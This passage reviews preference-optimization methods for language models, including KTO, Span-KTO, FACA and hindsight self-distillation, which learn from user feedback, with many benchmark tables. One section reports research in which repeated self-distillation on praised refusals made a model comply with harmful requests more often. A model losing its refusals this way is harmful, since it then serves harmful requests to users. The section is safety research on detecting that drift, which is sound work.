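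In a study with 300 responses, people preferred images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-KTO over the original model's images 75% of the time, and over those from a released DPO version 69% of the time. Automatic measures were less decisive, and on two of the five, Diffusion-KTO beat the DPO version only 52% and 53% of the time. The training labels came from pairwise comparisons, and any image preferred at least once counted as good. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar loss to diffusion language models.

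### Recent comparisons with DPO and reinforcement learning

Many papers that introduce a new loss test it on different models and data, which makes their results hard to compare. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same software and settings for each loss. The models generated preference pairs from mathematics problems, so the labels weren't naturally unpaired. These are the scores on GSM8K:

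| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on new answers | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not tested |

In Li's comparison, KTO did slightly better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and worse at seven billion. Li also trained models at 1.5 billion parameters with 20 different losses, including DPO and KTO, running each five times. None did significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. On a harder mathematics test, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.6 points of each other. Reinforcement learning's lead at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore not extend to other tasks or to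 larger models.

Programs can be labelled without pairs because each one passes or fails its tests on its own. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with KTO and DPO on programs from the same pool. In one set of seven scores, KTO was higher on five and DPO on two, with no difference larger than 1.2 points. KTO could also use programs that couldn't be paired with one that had the opposite test result.

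KTO had a clearer advantage in the Bathys search models. Chen and colleagues took some of the training data from the search agent's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and some from contrasting a stronger model's attempts with failed searches. They also used KTO to prepare the models for further reinforcement learning, so developers can combine the two.

None of these comparisons used ratings that users had left on individual answers. The results suggest that KTO and DPO often perform similarly when both can use the data, so the available labels are a better basis for choosing between them than small differences in benchmark scores.

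| Loss | Data it needs | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better | A reference model |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | A reference model, and weights if the labels are unbalanced |
| BCO | Single answers marked good or bad | A reference model and a running average of scores |
| DRO | Single answers with a numerical or good-or-bad reward | A reference model and a second network for the baseline |
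| Humanline KTO | Single labelled answers that the starting model considers reasonably probable | Regular updates to the reference model |
| KTO in repeated rounds | New labels on the current model's answers | Users or a reward model to supply labels each round |
| GRPO | Several new answers to each prompt, each with a reward | A reward model or automatic test |
| Diffusion-KTO | Single images marked good or bad | A reference image model |

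## Assigning credit to spans of a conversation

A coding session contains several responses, and developers could give them all one label, such as the Qwen judge's verdict on the whole conversation. In the example conversation, the assistant wrote a parser that crashed, a fix that worked and a set of tests. The log-ratio of the session is the sum of the log-ratios of these responses:

$$\rho_{\text{session}} = \rho_{\text{parser}} + \rho_{\text{fix}} + \rho_{\text{tests}}$$

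KTO would therefore push all three in the same direction with the same force. Training makes the broken parser more probable if the judge labels the session a success, and makes the fix less probable if the judge labels it a failure.

Over thousands of sessions, some of these mistakes cancel out, because broken parsers should be more common in failed sessions than in successful ones. But the signal is weak when most sessions are mixed. The Qwen judge rated more than half of its conversations as partial successes, which fit neither label. Even in failed conversations, about two in five responses drew no complaint.

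### How Span-KTO labels each response

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team introduces Span-KTO, which splits a session at each user message and gives each response its own label. A span is everything the agent wrote in response to one request, including explanations, tool calls and code. If the agent writes a parser and the response gets a negative label, the parser's correct lines get that label too.

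The judge labels each span based on the user's next message. The pasted error makes the span containing the parser negative. A reply of "Works, now add tests" would make the span containing the fix positive, but "now add tests" alone would leave it neutral.

For each positive or negative span $S_k$, Span-KTO adds up the log-ratios of the tokens:

$$\rho_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} \rho(y_t)$$

Here $\rho(y_t)$ is the log-ratio of one token, but the model still reads the whole conversation up to that token. The log-ratio of the fix therefore measures how much more probable the fix has become given that parser and error message.

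KTO estimates its reference point by pairing prompts with the wrong answers, which means running the model on extra text. Span-KTO instead keeps a moving average of the log-ratios it has already calculated. After each batch, with an average log-ratio of $\bar\rho$, it updates the reference point $z$:

$$z \leftarrow \alpha z + (1-\alpha)\bar\rho$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the reference point is 10 and the new batch averages 20, the reference point moves to 11. This takes less compute than KTO's method, but it measures something different. About 85% of the labelled spans are negative, so the average mostly reflects responses that training is making less probable. It can also fall below zero, which KTO's reference point can't.

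The loss for each span has the same form as KTO's, apart from a constant:

$$\ell(S_k) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_k - z)\big) & \text{if the span is positive} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\big(\beta(z - \rho_k)\big) & \text{if the span is negative} \end{cases}$$

The team adds ordinary cross-entropy, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, for the neutral tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Span-KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\ell(S_k)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{neutral}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

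The second term trains the model to imitate every neutral response. Most labels are neutral, so Span-KTO trains the model to copy most of the log. This softens the effect of the judge's strict rules, because the fix becomes more probable even if the judge labels it neutral. But the model also learns to copy neutral responses that the user never checked.

### Why the preference strength is so small

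The team sets $\beta$ at 0.01, a tenth of the value in the earlier KTO example. Spans can be much longer than chat answers, so their log-ratios can be much larger. Suppose training has made each token in a 2,000-token span about 5% more probable, which adds 0.05 to the log-ratio per token. The total is 100. With the reference point at zero, different values of $\beta$ have these effects:

| $\beta$ | $\beta\rho$ | Size factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | Size of update ($\beta$ × size factor) | Average score on three SWE-bench tests |
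|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | Not reported |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.0021 | 43.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.0020 | 47.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.0012 | 45.5% |

At 0.1, the span would have almost no further influence on training, whereas at 0.01 it keeps most of its influence.

However, this flattening can't explain why $\beta = 0.02$ did worse than 0.01, since the two values give almost equal updates in this example. The difference more likely comes from the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and doubling $\beta$ doubles the size of each update. The team similarly attributes the lower score to overly aggressive updates.

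A small $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem for very long responses. With the same change per token, a 10,000-token span has a log-ratio of 500, and its size factor falls to 0.007 even at $\beta = 0.01$. Dividing the log-ratio by the span's length would prevent this. The general family of losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues define allows it, but Span-KTO uses the plain sum.

### Results on coding tasks

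The team compared Span-KTO with two forms of imitation. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning copies every response in the log, whatever the user thought of it. Reweighted fine-tuning copies them too, but multiplies the loss on each token by a weight that depends on its label $p_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RW}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(p_t)\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The weights are 1.2 for positive tokens, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. Reweighting changes how strongly the model imitates a bad response, but does not train the model to avoid it.

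On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.2%, reweighting 55.2% and Span-KTO 59.8%. Span-KTO's largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering test, where it scored 28.1% against 14.8%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of its coding environment, reweighting did almost as well as Span-KTO (67.0% against 67.4%), while ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.3%.

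The team did not compare Span-KTO with a version of KTO that gives one label to each session or whole answer, so these results don't show that dividing the session into spans caused the improvement. It may come simply from training the model to avoid bad responses, and a cruder method might have achieved much of the same gain.

The team compared the best checkpoint from each method. If it chose those checkpoints by their scores on these same benchmarks, all the scores are probably a little too high, especially for methods whose results fluctuate during training. In a separate experiment, the best Span-KTO checkpoint from the first pass through the data averaged 42.2% on the three SWE-bench tests, close to the 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and a second pass raised this to 47.8%. If the other methods had less training, part of Span-KTO's lead comes from the extra pass.

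Span-KTO also seemed to change how agents behave when they fail. A judge model scored their work on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six areas, matching the six kinds of complaint in the labels. On tasks the agents solved, Span-KTO's scores were between 0.5% and 6.8% higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. On unsolved tasks, its scores were 34.5% higher for efficiency, 26.5% higher for communication and 13.9% higher for avoiding execution errors. The team reported that the agent made fewer pointless retries and explained problems more clearly.

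This would help someone waiting for an agent that can't finish the job. But inefficiency and poor communication together account for only 7% of the complaints, so the training may have changed the agent's general habits more than it corrected the faults users mentioned most. The two models also failed on different sets of tasks, which makes the exact percentages hard to interpret.

### What the model learns from bad responses

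Developers could simply remove every response that drew a complaint and imitate the rest. The Qwen Team tested this by changing the weight on negative tokens in reweighted fine-tuning:

| Weight on negative tokens | Average score on three SWE-bench tests |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (the fine-tuning baseline) | 41.8% |

Discarding the negative tokens lowered the score by 4.6 points. Removing whole conversations that failed or that the user abandoned didn't help much either. The team concludes that bad responses still contain useful material. This is plausible, since an agent that writes a broken parser may first have found the right file and run the right commands. However, halving the weight of the negative tokens did more harm than discarding them. It is hard to see why, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

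Span-KTO's success is also surprising if these responses are so useful. It trains the model to make them less probable, yet it scored about ten points higher than fine-tuning without them. Perhaps the model can learn what to avoid from bad examples, which it can't do when they are removed. KTO's bounded loss also limits how much each bad example can change the model, so the model may learn to avoid the fault without forgetting how to find files and run commands.

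The team also tested lower values of $\lambda_l$, the weight on negative spans in Span-KTO. The average score fell from 42.2% at 1.0 to 41.3% at 0.6 and 40.5% at 0.3, and the three weights ranked in the same order on all three SWE-bench tests. Because complaints far outnumber praise, the balancing rule from Ethayarajh and colleagues would give an even lower weight, between about 0.12 and 0.18 when positive spans have a weight of 1.

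The team takes this to mean that the imbalance does no harm at the span level. Another explanation is that the neutral responses already supply the missing good examples, since Span-KTO makes both neutral and positive responses more probable, and together these outnumber negative ones by about four to one.

Lowering $\lambda_l$ also weakens the preference loss relative to the imitation loss, so the experiment changed two things. The team could have tested the balancing rule separately by raising the weight on positive spans while lowering the weight on negative ones, keeping their combined influence constant.

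Unequal weights also lowered benchmark scores in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, where good labels outnumbered bad ones by about 2.5 to one. Raising the weight on bad functions to 2.5 slightly lowered the score on one difficult benchmark, and raising the weight on bad programs lowered the score on another, LiveCodeBench, from 12.7% to 4.9%. The balancing rule is therefore a useful starting point for whole answers, but developers who combine several losses need to test the weights again.

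### Testing whether the position of the credit matters

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison missing from the Qwen experiment. They trained customer-service agents with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A language model played the customer, and the agent earned a reward if the database was in the right state when the session ended. In the control version, every token in a session received the same reward.

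The researchers' method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), also gives each response credit for the customer's next reaction. Its units are the same as the Qwen Team's spans. If the customer confirms a result, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for, the response scores 1. If the customer challenges it, asks for clarification or changes the goal, it scores −1. Vague replies score 0. FACA compares each score with those at the same point in the other attempts, then adds the result to the credit for the final outcome:

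$$A_{k,q} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + 0.5\,A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q}$$

Here $k$ is the attempt and $q$ is the position of the response within it. Suppose eight agents attempt the same task, and six customers confirm their agent's first response while two challenge it. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each confirmed response has a reaction advantage of 0.58 and each challenged one has −1.73. If a session ends well and has an outcome advantage of 1, a confirmed first response receives 1.29 in total and a challenged one receives 0.13. An agent that makes an early mistake and repairs it therefore gets little credit for the mistake.

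FACA raised the average score across nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with eight billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. These are averages of three training runs per method, and FACA scored higher in all of them. But most of the gain came from the two telecom domains. Without those, the smaller model improved from 35.9% to 38.6% and the larger one only from 43.7% to 44.0%. In the telecom tasks, customers must also operate their own devices, so the agent has to guide them as well as use its tools. Customers' reactions may be especially informative about how well it guides them.

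The researchers also tested whether FACA needed to assign each reaction to the right response. The smaller model lost its advantage over the control when they shifted the reactions by one response, and also when they randomised whether reactions counted as good or bad. This is good evidence that position matters, although each variant was trained only once.

The simulated customer privately stated what kind of reaction it was giving, so Zhao and colleagues didn't need a judge to interpret its message. Real logs don't include such statements, so a judge would have to label the reactions, and errors in those labels could remove some of the benefit.

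### Assigning credit within a response

Even with the right label on each response, the model may still learn to avoid the forty correct lines in the parser. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave separate labels to the steps of a mathematical solution. A judge model with access to the correct solution marked each step right or wrong, while a simple program checked the final answer. The function-level study did the same for code, using automatic tests to label each function. Both methods add a KTO loss for the parts to the KTO loss for the whole:

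$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{parts}}$$

The extra labels helped in both cases, but not by much. After three rounds of training, a Llama model with eight billion parameters solved 63.2% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with labels for each step and 60.6% with ordinary KTO, a difference of 13 problems. The starting model solved 53.4%, so ordinary KTO alone produced most of the improvement. With step labels, 19.9% of the solutions that reached the right final answer still contained a faulty step, compared with 21.1% with ordinary KTO.

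Function labels raised a three-billion-parameter model's score from 11.5% to 12.8% on the hard version of BigCodeBench, a programming test. The method beat ordinary KTO there in all three training runs but made almost no difference on easier tests.

The function-level study also checked whether its labels identified the faults. The researchers tested each function, such as one that parses dates, by placing it in a correct version of the program. They then took programs that failed and replaced the functions labelled bad with correct ones. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, whereas replacing the same number of functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

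A judge model was a poor substitute for running the tests. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed the tests, but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed, and training on its labels produced a worse model. The Qwen judge has a different task, because it reads a user's reaction instead of checking the code. But a judge asked to find the faulty line behind a complaint might have the same problem.

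Local labels also can't replace a label for the whole result. Removing the whole-program loss in the function-level study lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score to 10.0%, below ordinary KTO. A program can fail even if each function passes its own tests, because the tests may be incomplete or the functions may not work together. Span-KTO has no loss for the whole session, although the Qwen judge also rated complete conversations. Adding those ratings might help when each response satisfies the user but the finished software doesn't work.

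Developers can also estimate which tokens matter without labelling them. Kotoge and Sasaki (2025), in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, applied this idea to characters with more than one pronunciation. They trained one model, $\pi^+$, with KTO on recordings labelled good or bad, and another, $\pi^-$, with the labels swapped. They then weighted each token in a token-level version of KTO by

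$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)}\right)^{\mu}$$

with limits on the ratio to prevent extreme weights. Both probabilities depend on the text and on the sounds so far. The constant $\mu$ is positive for good recordings and negative for bad ones. If the two models disagree strongly about the sounds for one character, those sounds receive more weight in training.

On a Chinese character with two readings, the token weights raised accuracy from 83.2% with ordinary KTO to 89.8%. On a Japanese word, ordinary KTO raised accuracy from about 68% to 93% for a female voice, and the token weights added less than two points. Most of the Japanese gain came from using unpaired recordings, since only 10.5% of the sentences had both a good and a bad version.

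People can also mark the relevant words themselves. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight spans they liked or disliked in long answers, which could be as short as a word, and give their reasons. A model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each version of the answer formed a preference pair with the next.

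Pairing an answer with an edited version of it directs the credit to the edited passage. The text before that passage is identical in both versions, so its log-ratios cancel when DPO subtracts one answer's score from the other's. But DPO sometimes failed badly on such similar answers, and a related loss worked better.

Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. This 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but its 95% confidence interval is 4 to 247 points, so the true gap could be much smaller. A model trained on pairs of the original answer and the final rewrite reached 1612, so the intermediate versions may have added little. The main benefit probably came from using the annotators' comments to improve the answers.

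Annotators took only 9% longer to choose between two answers when they also marked passages. Different annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had to mark every fault. They suggest letting ordinary users highlight passages in the answers they receive, as an alternative to a thumbs-down. A programmer who highlighted the line that crashed would give the developer a reason to change that line and leave the rest alone.

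## Assigning credit to tokens by rereading the answer after the user's reply

A user's reply often shows which part of an answer was wrong, even if the user highlights nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the model itself to find that part, through a form of self-distillation. They add the reply to the model's context and measure how the probability of each token in the original answer changes. Training then makes a token less probable if the reply lowered its probability, and more probable if the reply raised it. This requires no judge model, preference pairs or rewritten answers.

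### How the method scores each token

The method compares the same model under two prompts. The ordinary policy sees only the conversation $x$. The hindsight policy also sees the user's follow-up message $o$, with an instruction to use it as a guide to answering. Neither writes anything new. Each assigns a probability to every token $y_i$ of the answer the user has already seen. Call this probability $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it. The token's advantage is the difference between their logarithms:

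$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Both probabilities come from the current model, whereas the log-ratio in DPO and KTO compares the current model with a reference model.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

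| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

The comma is penalised most because the answer should have ended there. The probabilities of later tokens change little, since each depends on the text before it. After "YES, water", the model will probably continue with "is" whether or not the complaint is in its context. A single bad label for the whole answer would have made "YES" less probable too.

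These advantages can go straight into the policy gradient. The same method can also be written as a loss that trains the ordinary policy to match the hindsight policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means training treats the hindsight policy as a fixed target. This loss compares the probabilities of every next token, while the policy gradient uses only the token in the answer. Suppose the reply raises the probability of stopping after "YES" from 0.35 to 0.96. The loss raises that probability directly, whereas the policy gradient raises it indirectly by making the comma in the answer less probable. The two updates are equal when averaged over answers from the current model. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the policy gradient because it is simpler.

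For a live assistant, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the software stores the log-probability of each token.
2. The user replies. If the user leaves instead, the model learns nothing from that answer.
3. The same model rescores the answer with the reply in its prompt.
4. The differences between the two sets of log-probabilities become the advantages for one update to the model.

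For old logs, the researchers apply the same calculation to answers that other models wrote. This makes the training off-policy, so the updates are biased.

The method also needs no rule for messages like "now add tests". In the researchers' examples, a request to make an email more formal gave words such as "Hey" and "Quick" strongly negative advantages. When the user instead asked "What is 27*4?" after requesting an email, the advantages were close to zero throughout. A change of subject therefore has little effect on training, even if the user changed it because they were dissatisfied and gave up.

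### When the method would maximise the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their method to ordinary reward maximisation through two idealised assumptions. The conversation $x$ stays the same throughout, so the formulas can leave it out:

$$p(o \mid y) \propto p(o)\, e^{r(y,o)}, \qquad \pi(y \mid o) \propto \pi(y)\, p(o \mid y)$$

Under the assumption on the left, users tend to send the replies that carry the most reward $r$. Under the one on the right, the model behaves like a Bayesian statistician and treats the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. If $r(y)$ is the average reward over the user's possible replies, the average advantage of a whole answer is

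$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\log \pi(y \mid o) - \log \pi(y)\big] = r(y) - \log Z(y)$$

where $Z(y)$ is the average of $e^{r(y,o)}$ over the replies that are typical for the prompt. The researchers conclude that the method implicitly maximises the user's reward, apart from this normalising term.

That exception matters because $Z(y)$, unlike the $Z(x)$ that cancels in DPO, differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 2 and another earns 5, whatever the user replies. Then $\log Z$ is 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so both have an average advantage of zero, even though the user would much prefer the second.

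The Bayesian assumption also describes the example poorly. A Bayesian who read "I said YES or NO only" would think it more likely that the assistant had written a whole sentence. The method requires the model to make that answer less likely instead. Models usually do this, presumably because the prompt tells them to use the reply as guidance. The argument for the method therefore depends on how models respond to such prompts in practice.

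### Results on real conversations and simulated users

The researchers trained four small models on WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that GPT-4 selected for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 14,000 of these conversations contained a follow-up message, yielding around 50,000 answers with replies. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

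| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
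| Olmo3-7B after fine-tuning, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the table gives no margins of error. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The researchers suggest that weaker models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. They also tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B, which may partly explain why it gained the most on AlpacaEval. On random conversations, Qwen3-8B kept about half of its AlpacaEval gain, so developers may still get some benefit without filtering their logs.

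The improvement did not come from imitating the logged answers, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The researchers report no training run with the replies shuffled between conversations, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from what users wrote and how much from some general effect of the hindsight prompt.

The method adapted much faster to individual simulated users. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the user's preferences switched to the opposite after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn, including one for fewer emojis, without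 losing the earlier ones.

The simulated users were unusually helpful because they were instructed to comment only on the preferences being tested. The model that played the user also judged the results, under instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The experiments show that the method can teach a style quickly from clear feedback, but not how quickly it would learn from real users, who may mention their preferences only occasionally.

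### Whether a change in probability marks the fault

The method assumes that if a complaint makes a token less probable, that token helped cause the complaint. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) tested a similar assumption on 400 solutions to mathematics problems. They rescored each solution twice, once after telling the model that the solution was correct and brilliant, and once after telling it that the solution was wrong and terrible. If the changes in probability reflected the verdict, praise and condemnation should have moved each token's probability in opposite directions.

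Between 8% and 10% of tokens changed noticeably under both prompts, and 91% to 96% of those moved in the same direction under both. The largest changes were often in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and mathematical symbols barely changed. So a prompt that condemned the solution mostly affected how the model phrased its reasoning and had little effect on the calculations where a mistake would be.

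He et al. then trained models with GRPO, which normally reinforces a solution based on whether its final answer is correct. For the tokens with the largest changes, they used the sign of the change instead. This reversed the direction of training for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, yet every version collapsed within about 30 updates and began repeating words such as "the" and "but". Giving the tokens with the largest changes slightly less credit than the others worked better than ordinary GRPO.

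These results are most worrying for replies like "this is wrong", which give only a verdict. A reply like "I said YES or NO only" also explains what was wrong, and *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that this kind of detail helps. It compared self-distillation using a correct solution with self-distillation using a critique of each step in the model's own attempt. The critiques worked better by 5.3 points and changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed. But a separate critic model wrote the critiques, and few users would go through an answer step by step.

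If praise and condemnation cause many of the same changes, subtracting one set from the other may not solve the problem. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*. They scored each token by how much more probable it was after a helpful explanation than after a plausible but wrong one. A correct solution outscored an incorrect one only 50.5% of the time, about as often as by chance. Adding token scores to training lowered accuracy to between 24% and 34%, compared with 64% for training on final answers alone.

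The approach worked much better on biology questions, where the hindsight prompt contained the right answer. On these questions, correct attempts outscored incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and self-distillation improved the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of correct and incorrect attempts before training. A developer with chat logs could have people rate a sample of answers, then check whether the good ones receive higher scores.

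### What happens when the feedback is shuffled

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of shuffling test missing from the WildFeedback experiment, but with an agent in the text game ALFWorld. The agent carries out household tasks, and the game describes the result of each action, for example that the agent has picked up an apple. The hindsight policy sees this description instead of a user's reply.

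With the correct description, the token that received the most credit in each action had 31% of the total on average. The top token's share fell to 14% with a description from another attempt, close to the 12% with no description. The assignment of credit therefore depended on the content of the feedback, at least in the one training run tested. This alone doesn't show that the credit went to the right tokens.

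In a more direct test, the researchers replaced some of the tokens in an action with similar words and let the agent continue. In helpful actions, replacing the tokens with the most credit reduced the agent's success rate by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing those with the least. In harmful actions, replacing the tokens with the most blame improved its success rate by 7.9 points more. Verbs and object names may explain part of these differences, since they tend to receive more credit and also matter more to what the agent does.

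Even so, dividing credit among tokens contributed less than deciding which actions deserved it. Removing the token scores made almost no difference in ALFWorld and lowered performance by about two points in each of two other environments. Removing the separate credit for each action lowered performance by 2.1 points in ALFWorld and 3.5 points in the environment with the longest tasks. Ma and colleagues also used the token scores more cautiously than Kleine Buening and colleagues, using the task's outcome to determine whether to reinforce an action and the hindsight policy only to divide the credit within it.

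### How praise for refusals weakened them

Small errors in the signal can build up when each updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied this in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, using a set-up similar to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. They chose 20 harmful requests that Qwen3-14B initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user praised these responses, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its own answers and the user's replies.

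Praise for refusing raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with on a separate test from 31% to 55%, although it should have strengthened the refusals. Replacing the praise with the irrelevant sentence "I like Owls" raised the share to 73%. An irrelevant message can therefore do considerable damage over many rounds, even if it seems to have little effect on a single answer.

The researchers reported the checkpoints where the effect was strongest, and training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause it. An ordinary log would also contain far fewer harmful requests than this training set. But mixing in random harmless requests did not prevent the problem, so a developer who uses this method repeatedly should retest the model's refusals after each round.

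### Combining the user's reaction with a verified outcome

Training mainly on a verified outcome is one way to limit these errors. FACA, which Zhao and colleagues developed for customer-service agents, does this by adding credit for customers' reactions to the credit for completing the task. It treats all tokens in a response alike, so it doesn't depend on how a customer's reply changes the tokens' probabilities.

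The outcome advantage can offset a customer's mistaken reaction. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the assistant for failures they couldn't see. Suppose such a failure has an outcome advantage of −1, and the customer's thanks give one response a reaction advantage of 0.58. FACA gives the reaction half weight, so the response's total advantage is −1 + 0.29 = −0.71, and training still makes the response less probable.

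Reactions are useful when the outcome provides no information. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, which happened in 39% of groups for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Reactions can still distinguish a helpful response from a confusing one in these groups.

In single training runs with the smaller model, the average score rose with the weight on reactions, from 34.7% without reaction credit to 36.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 39.4% with 0.5. Reversing the sign, so that training rewarded responses that customers challenged, lowered the score to 15.1%.

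The trained agents also did better on a different kind of task, where a phone assistant has to offer help before the user asks for it. The smaller model completed 15 of 143 tasks, compared with 9 for the version trained on outcomes alone, and the larger one completed 19, compared with 15. The differences are small, and all the users were simulated. FACA also counts a user's change of mind against the assistant, even if the user simply thought of something else. Outside areas like coding and customer service, developers may have no outcome to verify.

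### Separating corrections from preferences

Self-distillation normally uses a user's whole message, which can combine several kinds of feedback. After receiving a date parser, someone might write, "It crashes on blank lines. Please add comments. And what should I call this project?" Every correct parser should handle blank lines, but not everyone wants comments, and the question about a name has nothing to do with the code.

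Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, developed a system called SLIFT that trains differently on each part. The original model splits the message and sorts the parts by asking whether every fully satisfactory answer to the original request would meet the user's demand:

| Kind of feedback | Example | What SLIFT does |
|---|---|---|
| Fix: every good answer would meet it | Cope with blank lines | Changes the model's default behaviour by self-distillation |
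| Spec: compatible with the request but optional | Add comments | Trains a second set of weights to suggest such changes when they suit the request |
| Null: unrelated, unclear or conflicting | Name the project | Ignores it |

For the fixes, the hindsight prompt contains only the relevant parts of the message. A second KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which should limit changes the user didn't ask for. The other set of weights processes each new request and draft answer, then either keeps the draft or outputs what the model should add. UNO's critic has a similar role.

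Perhaps only a small share of real feedback justifies a change for everyone. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from WildChat users this way, it labelled 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as optional preferences and 38% as unusable.

Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues on MemoryBench, where simulated users supply the feedback. These are averages over five runs:

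| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Self-distillation on fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Using the whole message barely helped one model and made the other slightly worse, so selecting the usable parts seems worthwhile. Treating fixes and preferences alike lowered Ministral's score from 53.2 to 51.1, even though SLIFT still discarded the unusable parts.

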